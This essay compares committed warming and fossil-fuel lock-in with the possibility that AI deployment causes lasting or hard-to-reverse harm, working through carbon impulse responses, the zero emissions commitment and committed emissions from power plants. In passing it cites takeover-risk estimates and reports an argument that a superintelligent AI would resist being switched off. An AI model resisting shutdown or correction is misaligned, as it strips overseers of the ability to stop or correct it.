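# Committed Warming and Carbon Lock-in as Models for Irreversibility in AI Deployment

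## The comparison and the terms it uses

Committed warming is the part of future climate change that past greenhouse gas emissions have already fixed, given some assumption about what people do next. Carbon lock-in is the way fossil-fuel technologies, institutions and habits reinforce one another and slow their own replacement. Committed warming comes mostly from physics, and carbon lock-in mostly from economics and politics. Together they mean that by the time people see the damage and want to stop it, some of it is unavoidable and the equipment that causes it is expensive to give up.

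People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have started to ask whether its spread through the economy could put society in a similar position. They mostly bring up climate change when responding to an argument about track records.

### The record of past technologies

Steam power, electricity and the internet are general-purpose technologies, which spread into nearly every kind of work. All of them did some damage, but most people would still say the world is better off with them. Optimists expect the same of AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* groups AI with electricity and the internet, describes it as a tool that people can and should control, and rejects "fast takeoff", the scenario in which AI systems far surpass human abilities in a short time.

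A more statistical version starts from base rates, or how often something has happened in the past. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the mere presence of technology cannot raise the risk far above its historical rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe as the essay defines it.

Estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction depend on which past events are counted. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander counted about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, for a rate near 0%. He also counted about a dozen occasions on which an intelligent species gave rise to a smarter one, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, for a rate near 100%. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected such comparisons more carefully, while granting that superhuman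 AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Depending on how he combined them, his starting probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,600, which is too much to settle the dispute.

The climate case gives critics a more specific argument because it concerns a technology on the optimists' own list, the steam engine. *Annex VII*, the glossary to the 2021 physical science report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research), calls the steam engine an important trigger of the industrial revolution and dates the strong rise in fossil fuel use from that revolution. Someone compiling steam's safety record in 1880 would have counted boiler explosions and left out the warming. In *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist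 Peter Katzenstein (2025) makes a similar complaint about the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose statistics of human progress cover violence, health and education but omit the sharp rise in carbon dioxide emissions.

Steam is one technology among many. It shows that a technology with a good record can still have great harm to come, but it doesn't by itself give us reason to think that AI has already committed us to such harm. Pinker also expects markets and innovation to deal with the environmental damage, and if they do, steam will still have done more good than harm.

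Committed harm matters more if people cannot stop adding to it. A reader's comment under *the technology bucket error*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone who gives AI a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of abundance can still believe that technology is generally good and find 10% far too high, because the stakes are so large and reversing course would be so difficult. The commenter thinks most other technologies are easier to reverse. That is an empirical claim, and fossil fuels are the best-studied exception.

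The question is whether AI deployment could accumulate harm, or become hard to stop, before anyone sees the problem. Fossil fuel use did both, but AI might do only one. A system could cause lasting damage but be easy to switch off, or cause no lasting damage but be very disruptive to lose.

Accidents are a different worry. In a 2026 interview with the Guardian, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, compared AI with nuclear power. According to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a Hungarian report on that interview, he likened the exploits of AI agents that came to light that summer to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He thought AI's Chernobyl could come that year or the next, perhaps as a worldwide blackout or a hack that took down the global payment system for a week. He expected people to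 recover and the shock to bring world leaders to their senses. An accident like that has a date and a cause that everyone can see, whereas the climate comparison deals with harm that is never bad enough on any single day to change anyone's mind.

### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, and a flow is the rate at which something adds to or subtracts from it. The carbon dioxide in the air is a stock and each year's emissions are a flow, so a country that cuts its emissions by a tenth is still adding to the total.

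Persistence is how long an effect lasts after its cause has stopped. Some of the carbon dioxide from the first steam engines is still in the air today.

The two ideas can be combined with simple arithmetic. The IPCC defines turnover time as *T* = *M*/*S*, where *M* is the size of the stock and *S* is the rate of removal. Some gases are removed at a rate proportional to their stock. The IPCC's example is CFC-11, which is removed only by light-driven reactions in the stratosphere. With a steady inflow *F*, the stock of such a gas levels off at *F* × *T*, where removal equals inflow.

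Suppose a factory releases two pollutants of this kind at 1 tonne a year each, and *T* is one year for the first and a hundred years for the second. The first levels off at 1 tonne and the second at 100. If the factory then closes, 63% of the first has gone a year later, against 1% of the second. Yet at the end of the factory's first year of operation there were about 0.6 tonnes of one and 1 tonne of the other, which is not much of a difference to go by. Much of the argument about AI comes down to which pollutant its harms resemble. A chatbot's wrong answer that the user corrects the same afternoon has a *T* of a few hours, and the loss of a skill that nobody teaches any more could have a *T* of decades. (Carbon dioxide itself is messier than either pollutant, because several processes remove it at very different speeds.)

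Lag is the delay between a cause and its visible effect. The ocean warms slowly, so this year's temperature reflects only part of the warming that greenhouse gases would cause if their concentrations stayed at today's level. People often confuse lag with persistence, which is how long the effect lasts. Sunburn appears hours after exposure but fades within days, while a tattoo is visible at once and stays. Fossil-fuel warming is both delayed and persistent, so people don't notice it in time and can't undo it once they do.

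An effect is irreversible if people cannot undo it within the period they care about, at a cost they would accept. The loss of an ice sheet that needs thousands of years to build up again is irreversible for anyone planning a coastal city. Under the IPCC's definition, which does not include cost, a changed state is irreversible on a given time scale if recovery through natural processes takes substantially longer than that. This works for a glacier, but a labour market or a school system has no natural rate of recovery in the same sense. People have to repair it, so the definition has to include cost.

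### Training, running and weights

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that simulate many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Hinton described the basic problem as deciding whether to increase or decrease the strength of a connection. Training repeats these adjustments as the network processes data, and the resulting numbers are the model weights. Running a model means computing its output for an input, such as a question, without changing the weights.

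Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can switch the model off for everybody. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

### Commitment always answers a "what if"

Commitment is future change that past actions have already fixed, given a stated assumption about what people do next. An example is sea level rise that continues after the last coal plant has closed. The IPCC defines commitment as "unavoidable" change that results from inertia in geophysical and socio-economic systems. The word "unavoidable" causes a lot of confusion because how much change counts as unavoidable depends on which assumption scientists use. Three assumptions matter most, and each has a rough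 AI counterpart.

| What people do from today | Climate figure | AI counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the level steady | Constant-composition commitment: the warming still to come if greenhouse gas concentrations stayed at today's level | The change still to come if people went on using AI exactly as much as they do now |
| Stop | Zero Emissions Commitment: the further warming or cooling after net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero | The effects that continue after people stop using a system |
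| Run what exists until the end of its life | Infrastructure commitment: the warming that would follow if existing equipment ran for its normal lifetime | The effects of systems already in place if their owners keep them until they would normally replace them |

None of these is a forecast. The first assumes constant concentrations, which require people to keep emitting at a reduced rate because oceans and plants keep taking up carbon dioxide. Because the definitions rest on different assumptions, two scientists who agree about the physics can give different figures for the warming "already in the pipeline", and a figure without its assumption is close to meaningless. The glossary of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming adds two more types. One assumes that emissions stay constant. The other assumes the lowest emission scenario judged feasible, which makes the definition depend on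 a political judgement.

The AI column is much less exact than the climate column. In the top row, the climate figure holds a stock fixed, but the use of AI is a flow, so the IPCC's constant-emissions case is a better match. The mismatch in the "stop" row is more serious. Modellers can compute what happens after emissions cease, because the ocean and the carbon cycle determine it, but what happens after people stop using an AI system depends on whether they retrain, rehire and rebuild. Katzenstein quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel on this difference, who says she knows which physical laws every air molecule must obey and has no equivalent for human beings.

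The bottom row fits best because in both cases the answer depends on how long owners keep what they buy. Even there, software doesn't wear out the way a power plant's boiler does, and becomes obsolete only when someone decides it is.

### Who has compared the two

Published comparisons of AI and climate change are mostly about risk and policy, with little on commitment. An energy researcher writing in Resources in 2026 called AI "climate change on steroids" and drew four lessons from energy and climate policy. The first is that governments should act against a catastrophe even if it is unlikely, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued about extreme warming. The second is that data-centre developers should bring benefits to the places that host them, as wind and solar companies increasingly do; local opposition has already halted or delayed roughly $156 billion of potential investment in the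 United States. The third is that governments could put part of AI's profits into permanent funds like Norway's. The fourth is that they should plan early for the workers who lose their jobs.

That article spends a sentence or two on irreversibility, arguing that a superintelligent genie would probably not want to go back into its bottle. This argument is about a machine that resists, but carbon dioxide stays in the air without resisting, so an argument from climate to AI ought to work for systems that do not resist either. The article also notes that the greatest climate risks lie decades or centuries ahead, while some AI experts describe catastrophes within the next several years. If they are right, the lag is much shorter, and the parallel with slow accumulation is weaker for those dangers.

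Katzenstein's chapter on the limits of knowledge treats global warming and AI as cases that mix calculable risk with plain uncertainty. He too compares AI to the steam engine, which engineers built before physicists worked out thermodynamics, since AI's inventors do not really understand how their product works either. The comparison makes a delayed discovery of harm easier to imagine, but it does not help estimate how much harm is pending.

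Shorter pieces focus on single points. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren writes that the most striking difference is that people understand the effects of transformative AI, such as those on the labour market, less well than those of climate change. The newsletter *Notes from the other existential risk* expresses doubt that anyone could pinpoint when AI flips from safe to dangerous, and suggests looking for preparations that hold up whichever scenario turns out to be right. The Ethics Centre has published a call for an AI counterpart to the IPCC, with an assessment perhaps every six months.

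In May 2023, shortly after he left Google, Hinton said that he did not want to devalue climate change but that AI "might end up being more urgent" (Reuters, *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, 2023). His reason was that climate change has a known remedy ("you just stop burning carbon. If you do that, eventually things will be okay"), whereas for AI it was "not at all clear what you should do".

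"Eventually" leaves out a lot, since ice would keep melting and seas would keep rising long after net zero, possibly, as Katzenstein writes, for hundreds of thousands of years. "Just" leaves out even more, because countries have known the remedy for decades and still burn carbon. Advice to stop building AI would be equally short. Thousands of people had signed an open letter that spring asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and in the same interview Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic". In both cases, stopping is easy to recommend but hard to do. The firmer difference is that climate scientists can calculate roughly what would happen if emissions stopped, while no comparable calculation exists for AI.

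## How long carbon dioxide lasts and how much warming is already committed

A molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air for about four years, on average, before a plant absorbs it or it dissolves in the sea. This is the turnover time, *T* = *M*/*S*, where *M* is the carbon in the atmosphere (more than 800 billion tonnes) and *S* is the amount that plants and seawater take up each year (roughly 200 billion tonnes). Almost all of that carbon returns to the air as plants and soils respire and decay, and as seawater warms. The molecules in the air are therefore replaced every few years, but the total amount hardly changes.

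If emissions stopped, the air would take far longer than four years to recover, because the added carbon has to move somewhere it won't soon return from, mainly the deep ocean. The four-year figure measures only how quickly carbon is swapped at the surface.

### What remains of a pulse

Joos, Roth and colleagues (2013), in *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions*, measured the slower process with fifteen climate models that include the carbon cycle. In each model they held carbon dioxide at 389 parts per million, its level in 2010, and then added 100 billion tonnes of carbon all at once. That is about nine years of emissions at the 2023 rate. (All amounts here are in tonnes of carbon, and one tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide.) They followed the pulse for up to 1,000 years and fitted a formula to the average of the models, known as an impulse response function:

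*R*(*t*) = 0.2173 + 0.2240 exp(−*t*/394.4) + 0.2824 exp(−*t*/36.54) + 0.2763 exp(−*t*/4.304)

*R*(*t*) is the fraction of the pulse still in the air after *t* years. Each "exp" term starts at 1 and loses 63% of its value over the number of years in its denominator. The four coefficients add up to 1 because the whole pulse is in the air at the start. The table shows the formula's results as percentages of the original pulse.

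| Part of the pulse | At the start | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No decay | 21.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Decays over 394 years | 22.4 | 21.3 | 17.4 | 1.8 |
| Decays over 36.5 years | 28.2 | 16.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Decays over 4.3 years | 27.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total still in the air | 100 | 59.6 | 40.9 | 23.5 |

About 41% of emitted carbon dioxide is still in the atmosphere after a century and about 23% after a millennium. About 40% leaves within the first 20 years and another 19% over the next 80. The models' average at 1,000 years is 25%, plus or minus 9 percentage points, slightly above the fitted curve's 23%, so the evidence supports nothing more precise than "about a quarter."

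Joos and colleagues warn against matching each row of the table to a physical process, since the coefficients are only fitting parameters. The first row does not imply that a fifth of the pulse stays in the atmosphere forever, because the formula covers only 1,000 years.

In the models, land and sea each absorb close to 20 billion of the 100 billion tonnes of carbon during the first two decades. Plants grow faster in air that is richer in carbon dioxide, and surface water dissolves some of the excess. After those two decades the land takes up little more. It holds 23 billion tonnes at year 100 but only 16 billion at year 1,000, because it releases some back. The ocean goes on absorbing carbon for centuries, at a pace that depends on how fast currents and mixing carry surface water down. It holds 33 billion tonnes at year 100 and 59 billion at year 1,000. Reactions with sea-floor sediments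 and the weathering of rocks remove what is still in the air then, over many millennia to a hundred thousand years.

The land figures are the least certain. In some runs, warming speeds up soil decay so much that the land loses carbon overall.

The formula also shows that constant emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide every year. The factory's pollutants levelled off once removal caught up with inflow, but carbon dioxide does not level off on any timescale people plan for. Emitting one tonne a year leaves 52 tonnes in the air after a century, 184 after 500 years and 310 after 1,000.

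How long a pulse of carbon dioxide stays in the air also depends on how much carbon people have already emitted. Seawater absorbs a smaller share of each new tonne as its carbon content rises, and warmer water holds less of the gas. When Joos and colleagues simulated a release of 5,000 billion tonnes, roughly what burning all fossil fuels would give, the average share left in the air over the first century was about twice that of a 100-billion-tonne pulse. One of their models, run under a scenario of very high emissions, still had more than 80% of the pulse in the air after 1,000 years. Later emissions therefore make earlier ones last longer. The IPCC noted in its 2021 report that there had been no new estimate of the response to a pulse since 2013.

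### Why the warming hardly falls

Three-fifths of a pulse of carbon dioxide has left the air after a century. In 2009 the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon and colleagues argued that the warming does not fall in proportion. They found that surface temperatures would not drop significantly for at least 1,000 years after emissions stopped, because the ocean takes up less and less heat as the carbon dioxide declines.

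The Earth's surface takes time to warm fully after carbon dioxide rises because the ocean warms slowly, a property called thermal inertia. Extra carbon dioxide traps heat, an effect called radiative forcing, measured in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet then warms until it sends as much heat to space as it receives. The ocean has stored about 91% of the heat the Earth has gained since 1971, and the atmosphere about 1%, according to *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (Palazzo Corner, Siegert and colleagues, 2023). While the deep ocean is still cold, it draws heat away from the surface and keeps the air cooler than it would eventually become.

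Joos and colleagues report that their pulse produces an immediate forcing of 0.61 watts per square metre. If the forcing stayed at that value, the surface would eventually warm by 0.49 °C, assuming a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) of 3 °C. But the forcing falls to 0.26 watts per square metre by year 100, enough for 0.21 °C of eventual warming, and to 0.16 watts by year 1,000, enough for 0.13 °C.

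In the models, the surface warms by about 0.20 °C within 20 years, stays near that value until year 100 and is still 0.14 °C warmer in year 1,000. It never warms by 0.49 °C because the equilibrium warming falls while the surface is still heating up. The surface reaches equilibrium after about a century, then cools very slowly as the equilibrium continues to fall. The likely range for year 100 is wide, from 0.02 to 0.34 °C, partly because the most detailed models have natural swings of several tenths of a degree, which can hide so small a signal.

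*Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission* (Ricke and Caldeira, 2014) combined the carbon results of the pulse models with the temperature behaviour of a separate set of climate models. It found a median of 10.1 years between an emission and its maximum warming, with a 90% range of 6.6 to 30.7 years. Most people who emit carbon dioxide today will therefore live to see its full effect on air temperature, and their descendants thirty generations from now will still experience it.

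### Two commitments that people confuse

For years scientists and journalists instead told the public that decades of further warming were certain whatever anyone did. Matthews (2023), in *How much additional global warming should we expect from past CO2 emissions?*, traces this claim to the design of early climate models, which had no carbon cycle. Modellers had to set the concentration of carbon dioxide themselves, and the easiest way to represent "no further change" was to hold it constant.

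They were measuring the constant-composition commitment. In 2005 the climate scientist Tom Wigley estimated that it could exceed 1 °C. That same year, Gerald Meehl and colleagues put it at about 0.5 °C by 2100 if concentrations had stopped rising in 2000. A set of such experiments in the IPCC's 2007 report also gave about 0.5 °C over 100 years.

The estimates were sound, but many readers mistook them for the warming that would follow if people stopped emitting. People would have to emit more than 59 billion tonnes in the first century alone to hold carbon dioxide at its level just after the pulse and keep the surface warming towards 0.49 °C. Most of the half degree of warming in the experiments that held the air's composition constant would likewise come from future emissions.

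Once modellers had added the carbon cycle, they could set emissions to zero and let the carbon dioxide concentration fall on its own. Temperature then stayed roughly constant, because the surface warming that occurred as the ocean gradually took up less heat nearly offset the cooling from the slowly falling concentration. The net temperature change after emissions stop is called the Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC), and it can be positive or negative.

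Because the two effects nearly cancel, the total amount of carbon people have emitted predicts global temperature well. The IPCC's best estimate is 1.65 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, with a likely range of 1.0 to 2.3 °C. The concentration of carbon dioxide is a worse predictor, and *Cumulative carbon as a policy framework for achieving climate stabilization* (Matthews, Solomon and Pierrehumbert, 2012) calls stabilising it an "awkward framework" because temperature takes so long to adjust to any given level. The paper instead proposes a carbon budget, in which the chosen temperature limit determines how much carbon people can emit in total. Matthews writes in his later article that long-term warming after emissions end equals total emissions times the warming per tonne, plus the zero emissions commitment (ZEC).

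### How well the two effects cancel

In *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (2020), MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues tested the cancellation in eighteen models for the ZECMIP project. Nine were full Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, the ocean and life on land in detail. The other nine were simpler models that can simulate thousands of years with little computing power.

In the main experiment, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year from its pre-industrial level of about 285 parts per million. Modellers calculate the emissions that would cause this rise, and when the total reaches 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, they abruptly cut emissions to zero. By 2023 people had emitted roughly 700 billion tonnes. ZEC50 is the average temperature in years 40 to 59 after the cut, minus the temperature when emissions stopped. Other runs stop at 750 or 2,000 billion tonnes, and in some,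 emissions follow a bell curve over a century instead of stopping suddenly.

In every model, carbon dioxide fell quickly after the cut and then more slowly. ZEC50 ranged from −0.36 °C to +0.29 °C across the models, with an average slightly below zero and a standard deviation of 0.19 °C. A few models kept warming for centuries, while others cooled steadily or warmed to a peak and then cooled. At 2,000 billion tonnes, the range widened to between −0.40 and +0.52 °C, so the commitment may grow with total emissions.

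The IPCC's 2021 assessment drew mainly on these runs. It concluded, with a probability above 66%, that ZEC50 is between −0.3 and 0.3 °C after 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon have been emitted. It had low confidence in whether ZEC50 is positive or negative and gave no estimate for longer periods. Palazzo Corner and colleagues describe the uncertainty as about 15% of the warming when emissions reach zero, based on an estimate that 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon causes about 2 °C of warming.

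At 1.65 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, 0.3 °C is the warming from about 180 billion tonnes, or sixteen years of emissions at the 2023 rate. If a government plans for a ZEC of zero and the actual value is +0.3 °C, warming will exceed its limit by 0.3 °C, even if every country keeps its promises.

The average near zero may also not be robust. Palazzo Corner and colleagues point out that it could come from simplifications the models share, from the way modellers tuned them, or from chance. Most of the full Earth system models ran for only a century after emissions stopped, which is too short to show how the deep ocean and ice sheets will respond. In a longer run of one Earth system model, with emissions stopped at 2 °C of warming, temperature fell for some decades and then rose for centuries, ending 0.5 °C warmer after 1,000 years. In another of the ZECMIP models, carbon dioxide began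 to rise again after about 600 years because soils were releasing it faster than the ocean could absorb it.

Part of the spread came from the experiment itself. Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025) noted in *flat10MIP* that a 1% annual rise in concentration requires emissions that keep growing. When the models in ZECMIP's main run reached 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, they were typically emitting 16 to 22 billion tonnes a year, compared with about 11 billion in the real world in 2023. On average, the second half of the carbon was emitted in 26 years. Emitting carbon this quickly leaves the planet further from balance when emissions stop, so it has more adjusting left to do.

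Their simpler experiment emits 10 billion tonnes a year for 100 years and then stops. Every model therefore follows the same emissions, whereas under the older design each had its own. Temperature stayed roughly constant after the halt, and ZEC50 was about 25 to 30% closer to zero than under the older design, both in models that warm and in models that cool. Warming per tonne was also about 0.1 °C lower at the halt. Ninety years later the two designs gave almost the same total warming, so part of the warming had come earlier under the older design.

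The change is modest. Sanderson and colleagues had only one run per Earth system model, and natural variability obscures differences of a tenth of a degree. They call the cancellation "fortuitous" and found no single theory that explains the models' behaviour both around net zero and long after it. Modellers preparing CMIP7, the next international round of climate simulations, have since adopted the experimental design, which should provide a larger sample.

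A second part of the study looked at undoing the warming. Emissions fell to zero by year 150, and people then took carbon dioxide out of the air until they had removed all 1,250 billion tonnes by year 300. Temperature returned to within 0.7 °C of its starting point, ending slightly above it in some models and below it in others. So global temperature is largely reversible in principle. Reversing it would take a century of removing 10 billion tonnes a year, about as much as people now emit, with equipment that hardly exists. Whether the warming counts as irreversible therefore depends on whether anyone would pay for the removal.

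The zero emissions commitment (ZEC) covers only carbon dioxide. If all human emissions stopped at once, the sulphate particles that mask part of the present warming would clear within weeks, while methane would take decades to decline, so the planet would warm at first and then slowly cool. Matthews adds that the larger source of unavoidable warming is the power plants, vehicles and political habits that nobody can change overnight.

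### Hansen's pipeline

The preprint *Global warming in the pipeline* (Hansen, 2022) reopened the argument over how much warming is still to come. It put climate sensitivity at at least about 4 °C, with a likely range of 3.5 to 5.5 °C, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C. The evidence comes from the ice ages. Scientists know fairly well how much less heat the Earth absorbed when ice sheets covered more of it and the air held less greenhouse gas. The more the planet cooled in response, the more sensitive its climate must be, and newer reconstructions suggest that it cooled more than previously thought.

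The journal version, *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), raised the estimate to 4.8 ± 1.2 °C. It also included the widely reported estimate that today's greenhouse gases would eventually cause 10 °C of warming, or 8 °C with the cooling effect of today's human-made aerosols included.

Other scientists disagreed about the sensitivity. Some experts in E&E News' *James Hansen is back with another dire climate warning* thought the planet might warm faster than earlier estimates indicated, while others thought Hansen had taken his results too far. Rob Jackson, who chaired the Global Carbon Project, expected him to be right that the IPCC had underestimated sensitivity "somewhat", according to a 2023 press report reproduced in the online compilation *Climate Sensitivity*. Hansen himself expected "scientific reticence". According to Scientific American's *Earth Reacts to Greenhouse Gases More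 Strongly Than We Thought*, he was discouraged by the reception of his 2016 paper that suggested modest warming could cause catastrophic melting in Greenland and Antarctica. Many researchers called that outcome unlikely.

The 10 °C is the warming that would arrive after the ocean and the ice sheets had fully adjusted to today's concentrations. That takes thousands of years, and carbon dioxide will not stay at today's level for that long unless people keep emitting, so the figure is not a forecast of the warming from past emissions, whoever is right about sensitivity. Hansen and his co-authors make the same point in their abstract, writing that "equilibrium warming is not 'committed' warming" and that a rapid phaseout of emissions would prevent most of it. Palazzo Corner and colleagues list "warming in the pipeline" among the phrases that lead people to confuse the two commitments. MacDougall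 and colleagues used the same phrase in their title to ask how much warming would follow once emissions reached zero, and they found close to none.

If Hansen is right that climate sensitivity is high, each tonne causes more warming and the remaining budget is smaller, but the ZECMIP models show no sign of a large delayed surge within fifty years of stopping emissions. Four of the eighteen are full Earth system models with sensitivities of 4.8 °C or more, the highest at 5.7 °C. Those four warm by 1.9 to about 2.6 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, compared with 1.1 °C for the least sensitive model. Yet none of the eighteen gave a ZEC50 above 0.29 °C at 1,000 billion tonnes. The ZEC50 figures cover only fifty years, and the models leave out most of what the ice sheets do.

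Carbon dioxide affects surface temperature with a lag of about a decade, and the effect lasts a very long time. When emissions stop, warming stops growing at about the same time, to within a few tenths of a degree, and then persists. An AI harm that behaved like global temperature would stop getting worse soon after people withdrew the system, but it would not reverse. People who compare AI with climate change often mean the opposite, a large harm that past actions have already made unavoidable but that has yet to appear. In the climate system, that kind of delayed harm occurs in the sea.

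### Sea level

Water expands as it warms, so sea level depends on the total heat the ocean has taken up. That total keeps rising as long as heat flows down into the ocean, even if the air has stopped warming. For the pulse of 100 billion tonnes, Joos and colleagues give only the rise from expansion, which is far smaller than the full rise because it leaves out melting ice.

| Years after the pulse | Warming of the surface air | Sea-level rise from expansion |
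| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.19 °C | 0.9 cm |
| 100 | 0.18 °C | 1.8 cm |
| 500 | 0.15 °C | 3.7 cm |
| 1,000 | 0.14 °C | 4.6 cm |

By year 20 the warming of the air is near its maximum, but sea level has risen by less than a fifth of its total rise by year 1,000. Between years 100 and 1,000 the warming falls by about a fifth, while the sea-level rise more than doubles. The estimate for year 1,000 is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 8 cm.

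These rises are measured in centimetres because the pulse is small. Solomon and colleagues estimated that thermal expansion alone would eventually raise the sea by at least 0.4 to 1.0 metres if carbon dioxide peaked above 600 parts per million this century. Wigley assumed constant atmospheric composition and estimated that the sea would continue to rise by about 10 cm per century, with an extreme range of 1 to 30 cm.

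Melting ice also raises the sea, but more slowly. When the air becomes too warm for an ice sheet, the sheet loses mass until it either disappears or shrinks to a size the new climate can support. Ice also flows towards the coast faster when warm water melts the floating shelves that hold it back. Palazzo Corner and colleagues expect ice and the deep ocean to respond with delays of centuries to millennia, so the sea will keep rising even if the zero emissions commitment (ZEC) is exactly zero.

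The IPCC projected in 2021 that the sea will rise over the next 2,000 years by about 2 to 3 metres if people limit warming to 1.5 °C, 2 to 6 metres at 2 °C, and 19 to 22 metres at 5 °C. Almost all of that rise will come after the temperature levels off.

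## Future emissions built into existing power plants, vehicles and factories

The zero emissions commitment describes a world in which people stop emitting carbon dioxide overnight. Nobody expects that, because people own power plants, blast furnaces, boilers and cars that burn fossil fuel, and they will probably go on using most of them for years. Committed emissions are the carbon dioxide that this equipment will emit if it runs for its normal lifetime. (Energy researchers count tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of carbon, and all amounts below follow them.)

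### Counting a plant's emissions when it opens

National statistics list emissions in the year they occur. Davis and Socolow (2014), in *Commitment accounting of CO2 emissions*, proposed listing them in the year the equipment starts running. A machine expected to run for five years and emit one tonne a year would appear in national statistics as one tonne in each of the five years, but in commitment accounts as five tonnes in the first. After three years, the machine has emitted three tonnes and two remain committed. If the owner scraps it after four years, the accountant reduces the remainder to zero and the total to four tonnes. If the owner keeps it for a sixth year, the total rises to six.

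For a power plant the calculation is a single multiplication:

Committed emissions = capacity × hours in a year × utilisation × emissions per unit of output × remaining years

Capacity is a power plant's maximum output, and utilisation is the share of that maximum it produces over a year. A coal plant with a capacity of 1 gigawatt would generate 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year if it ran at full capacity all year. At 55% utilisation it generates about 4.8 million. If each megawatt-hour releases 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the plant emits about 4.3 million tonnes a year, and its committed emissions over 25 more years of operation are about 108 million tonnes.

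Davis and Socolow found that coal plants built between 2000 and 2012 ran at 44% of capacity on average and released 1.09 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour. Over 40 years, that amounts to 167 million tonnes per gigawatt of capacity, compared with 83 million for gas plants. Every 6 gigawatts of new coal capacity or 12 gigawatts of new gas capacity therefore commits the world to roughly another billion tonnes.

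The same calculation for AI would lack one number, the equivalent of emissions per unit of output, because nobody has measured how much lasting harm results from a thousand hours of using an AI system.

### The estimates since 2010

Davis, Caldeira and Matthews (2010) calculated the first worldwide total for these emissions in *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure*. Until then, scientists had calculated only the physical part of the warming commitment. They estimated that existing equipment would emit 496 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2010 and 2060, with a range of 282 to 701 billion, and that global temperature would reach about 1.3 °C above its pre-industrial level, a rise that had mostly happened already.

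Davis and Socolow then tracked power plants alone over time. By 2012, plants opened since 1950 had a combined commitment of 629 billion tonnes of CO2, of which they had already emitted 322 billion and had 307 billion still to emit. The remaining amount had not fallen in any year since 1950, and it grew by about 4% a year between 2000 and 2012.

Yearly emissions statistics don't show this growth. The world's fossil-fuel power plants emitted about 14 billion tonnes in 2012, but the plants that opened that year will emit about 19 billion over 40 years. Davis and Socolow measure the growth by dividing the yearly change in remaining commitments by that year's emissions. The ratio is −1 if nobody builds anything, since the commitment then shrinks by exactly what the plants emit, and 0 if new plants add as much to the commitment as existing plants emit. Over the 20 years to 2011 it averaged −0.3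 in the United States and 3.1 in China, where the remaining commitment grew by about three tonnes for every tonne that plants emitted.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) again covered the full range of equipment in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, using data up to the end of 2018. The data included records for individual power plants worldwide, individual cement kilns and blast furnaces in China, and vehicle sales from 40 major countries and regions. If owners ran everything as they had in the past, existing equipment would emit 658 billion tonnes of CO2. Power plants account for 358 billion of this, industry for 162 billion and transport for 64 billion.

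Factories and road vehicles each emitted about 6 billion tonnes in 2018, but transport's share of future emissions is small because a vehicle lasts only about a third as long as industrial equipment. The data are weakest for equipment in homes, shops and farms, where Tong and colleagues had to use the age pattern of power plants. When they raised the assumed lifetime of this equipment from 20 to 60 years, the total rose only from 613 to 719 billion tonnes.

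Power plants then proposed or under construction would add another 188 billion tonnes, for a total of 846 billion. Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University who did not take part in the study, told Axios that the findings agreed with energy forecasting models and rested on empirical data and a fairly transparent analysis (Axios, *Existing energy infrastructure could send global temperatures 1.5°C above preindustrial levels*).

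The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions gave almost the same totals, 660 and 850 billion tonnes. Both sets of figures are some years old. Equipment that was running in 2018 has since emitted part of its commitment, and owners have bought more, though how much more is hard to say. It must be a lot, because Tong and colleagues calculated that emissions would fall by about 10% a year if nobody installed anything new. Fossil emissions instead grew by an average of 0.8% a year over the decade to 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025).

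### How much depends on the assumed lifetime

Nobody knows when a given plant will close, so researchers assume a lifetime. Davis and Socolow used 40 years, then repeated the calculation with other values. The table shows the remaining commitment of power plants in 2012, in billions of tonnes.

| Assumed lifetime | World | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 98 | 48 | 8 |
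| 30 years | 192 | 88 | 18 |
| 40 years | 307 | 129 | 34 |
| 50 years | 439 | 171 | 57 |
| 60 years | 578 | 212 | 84 |

Doubling the lifetime from 20 to 40 years triples the world total because only the remaining years count. A 15-year-old plant has 5 years left if plants last 20 years and 25 if they last 40, so the longer lifetime makes its commitment five times as large. The effect is strongest where plants are old. The American figure rises tenfold between the top and bottom rows, while the Chinese figure rises about 4.5-fold.

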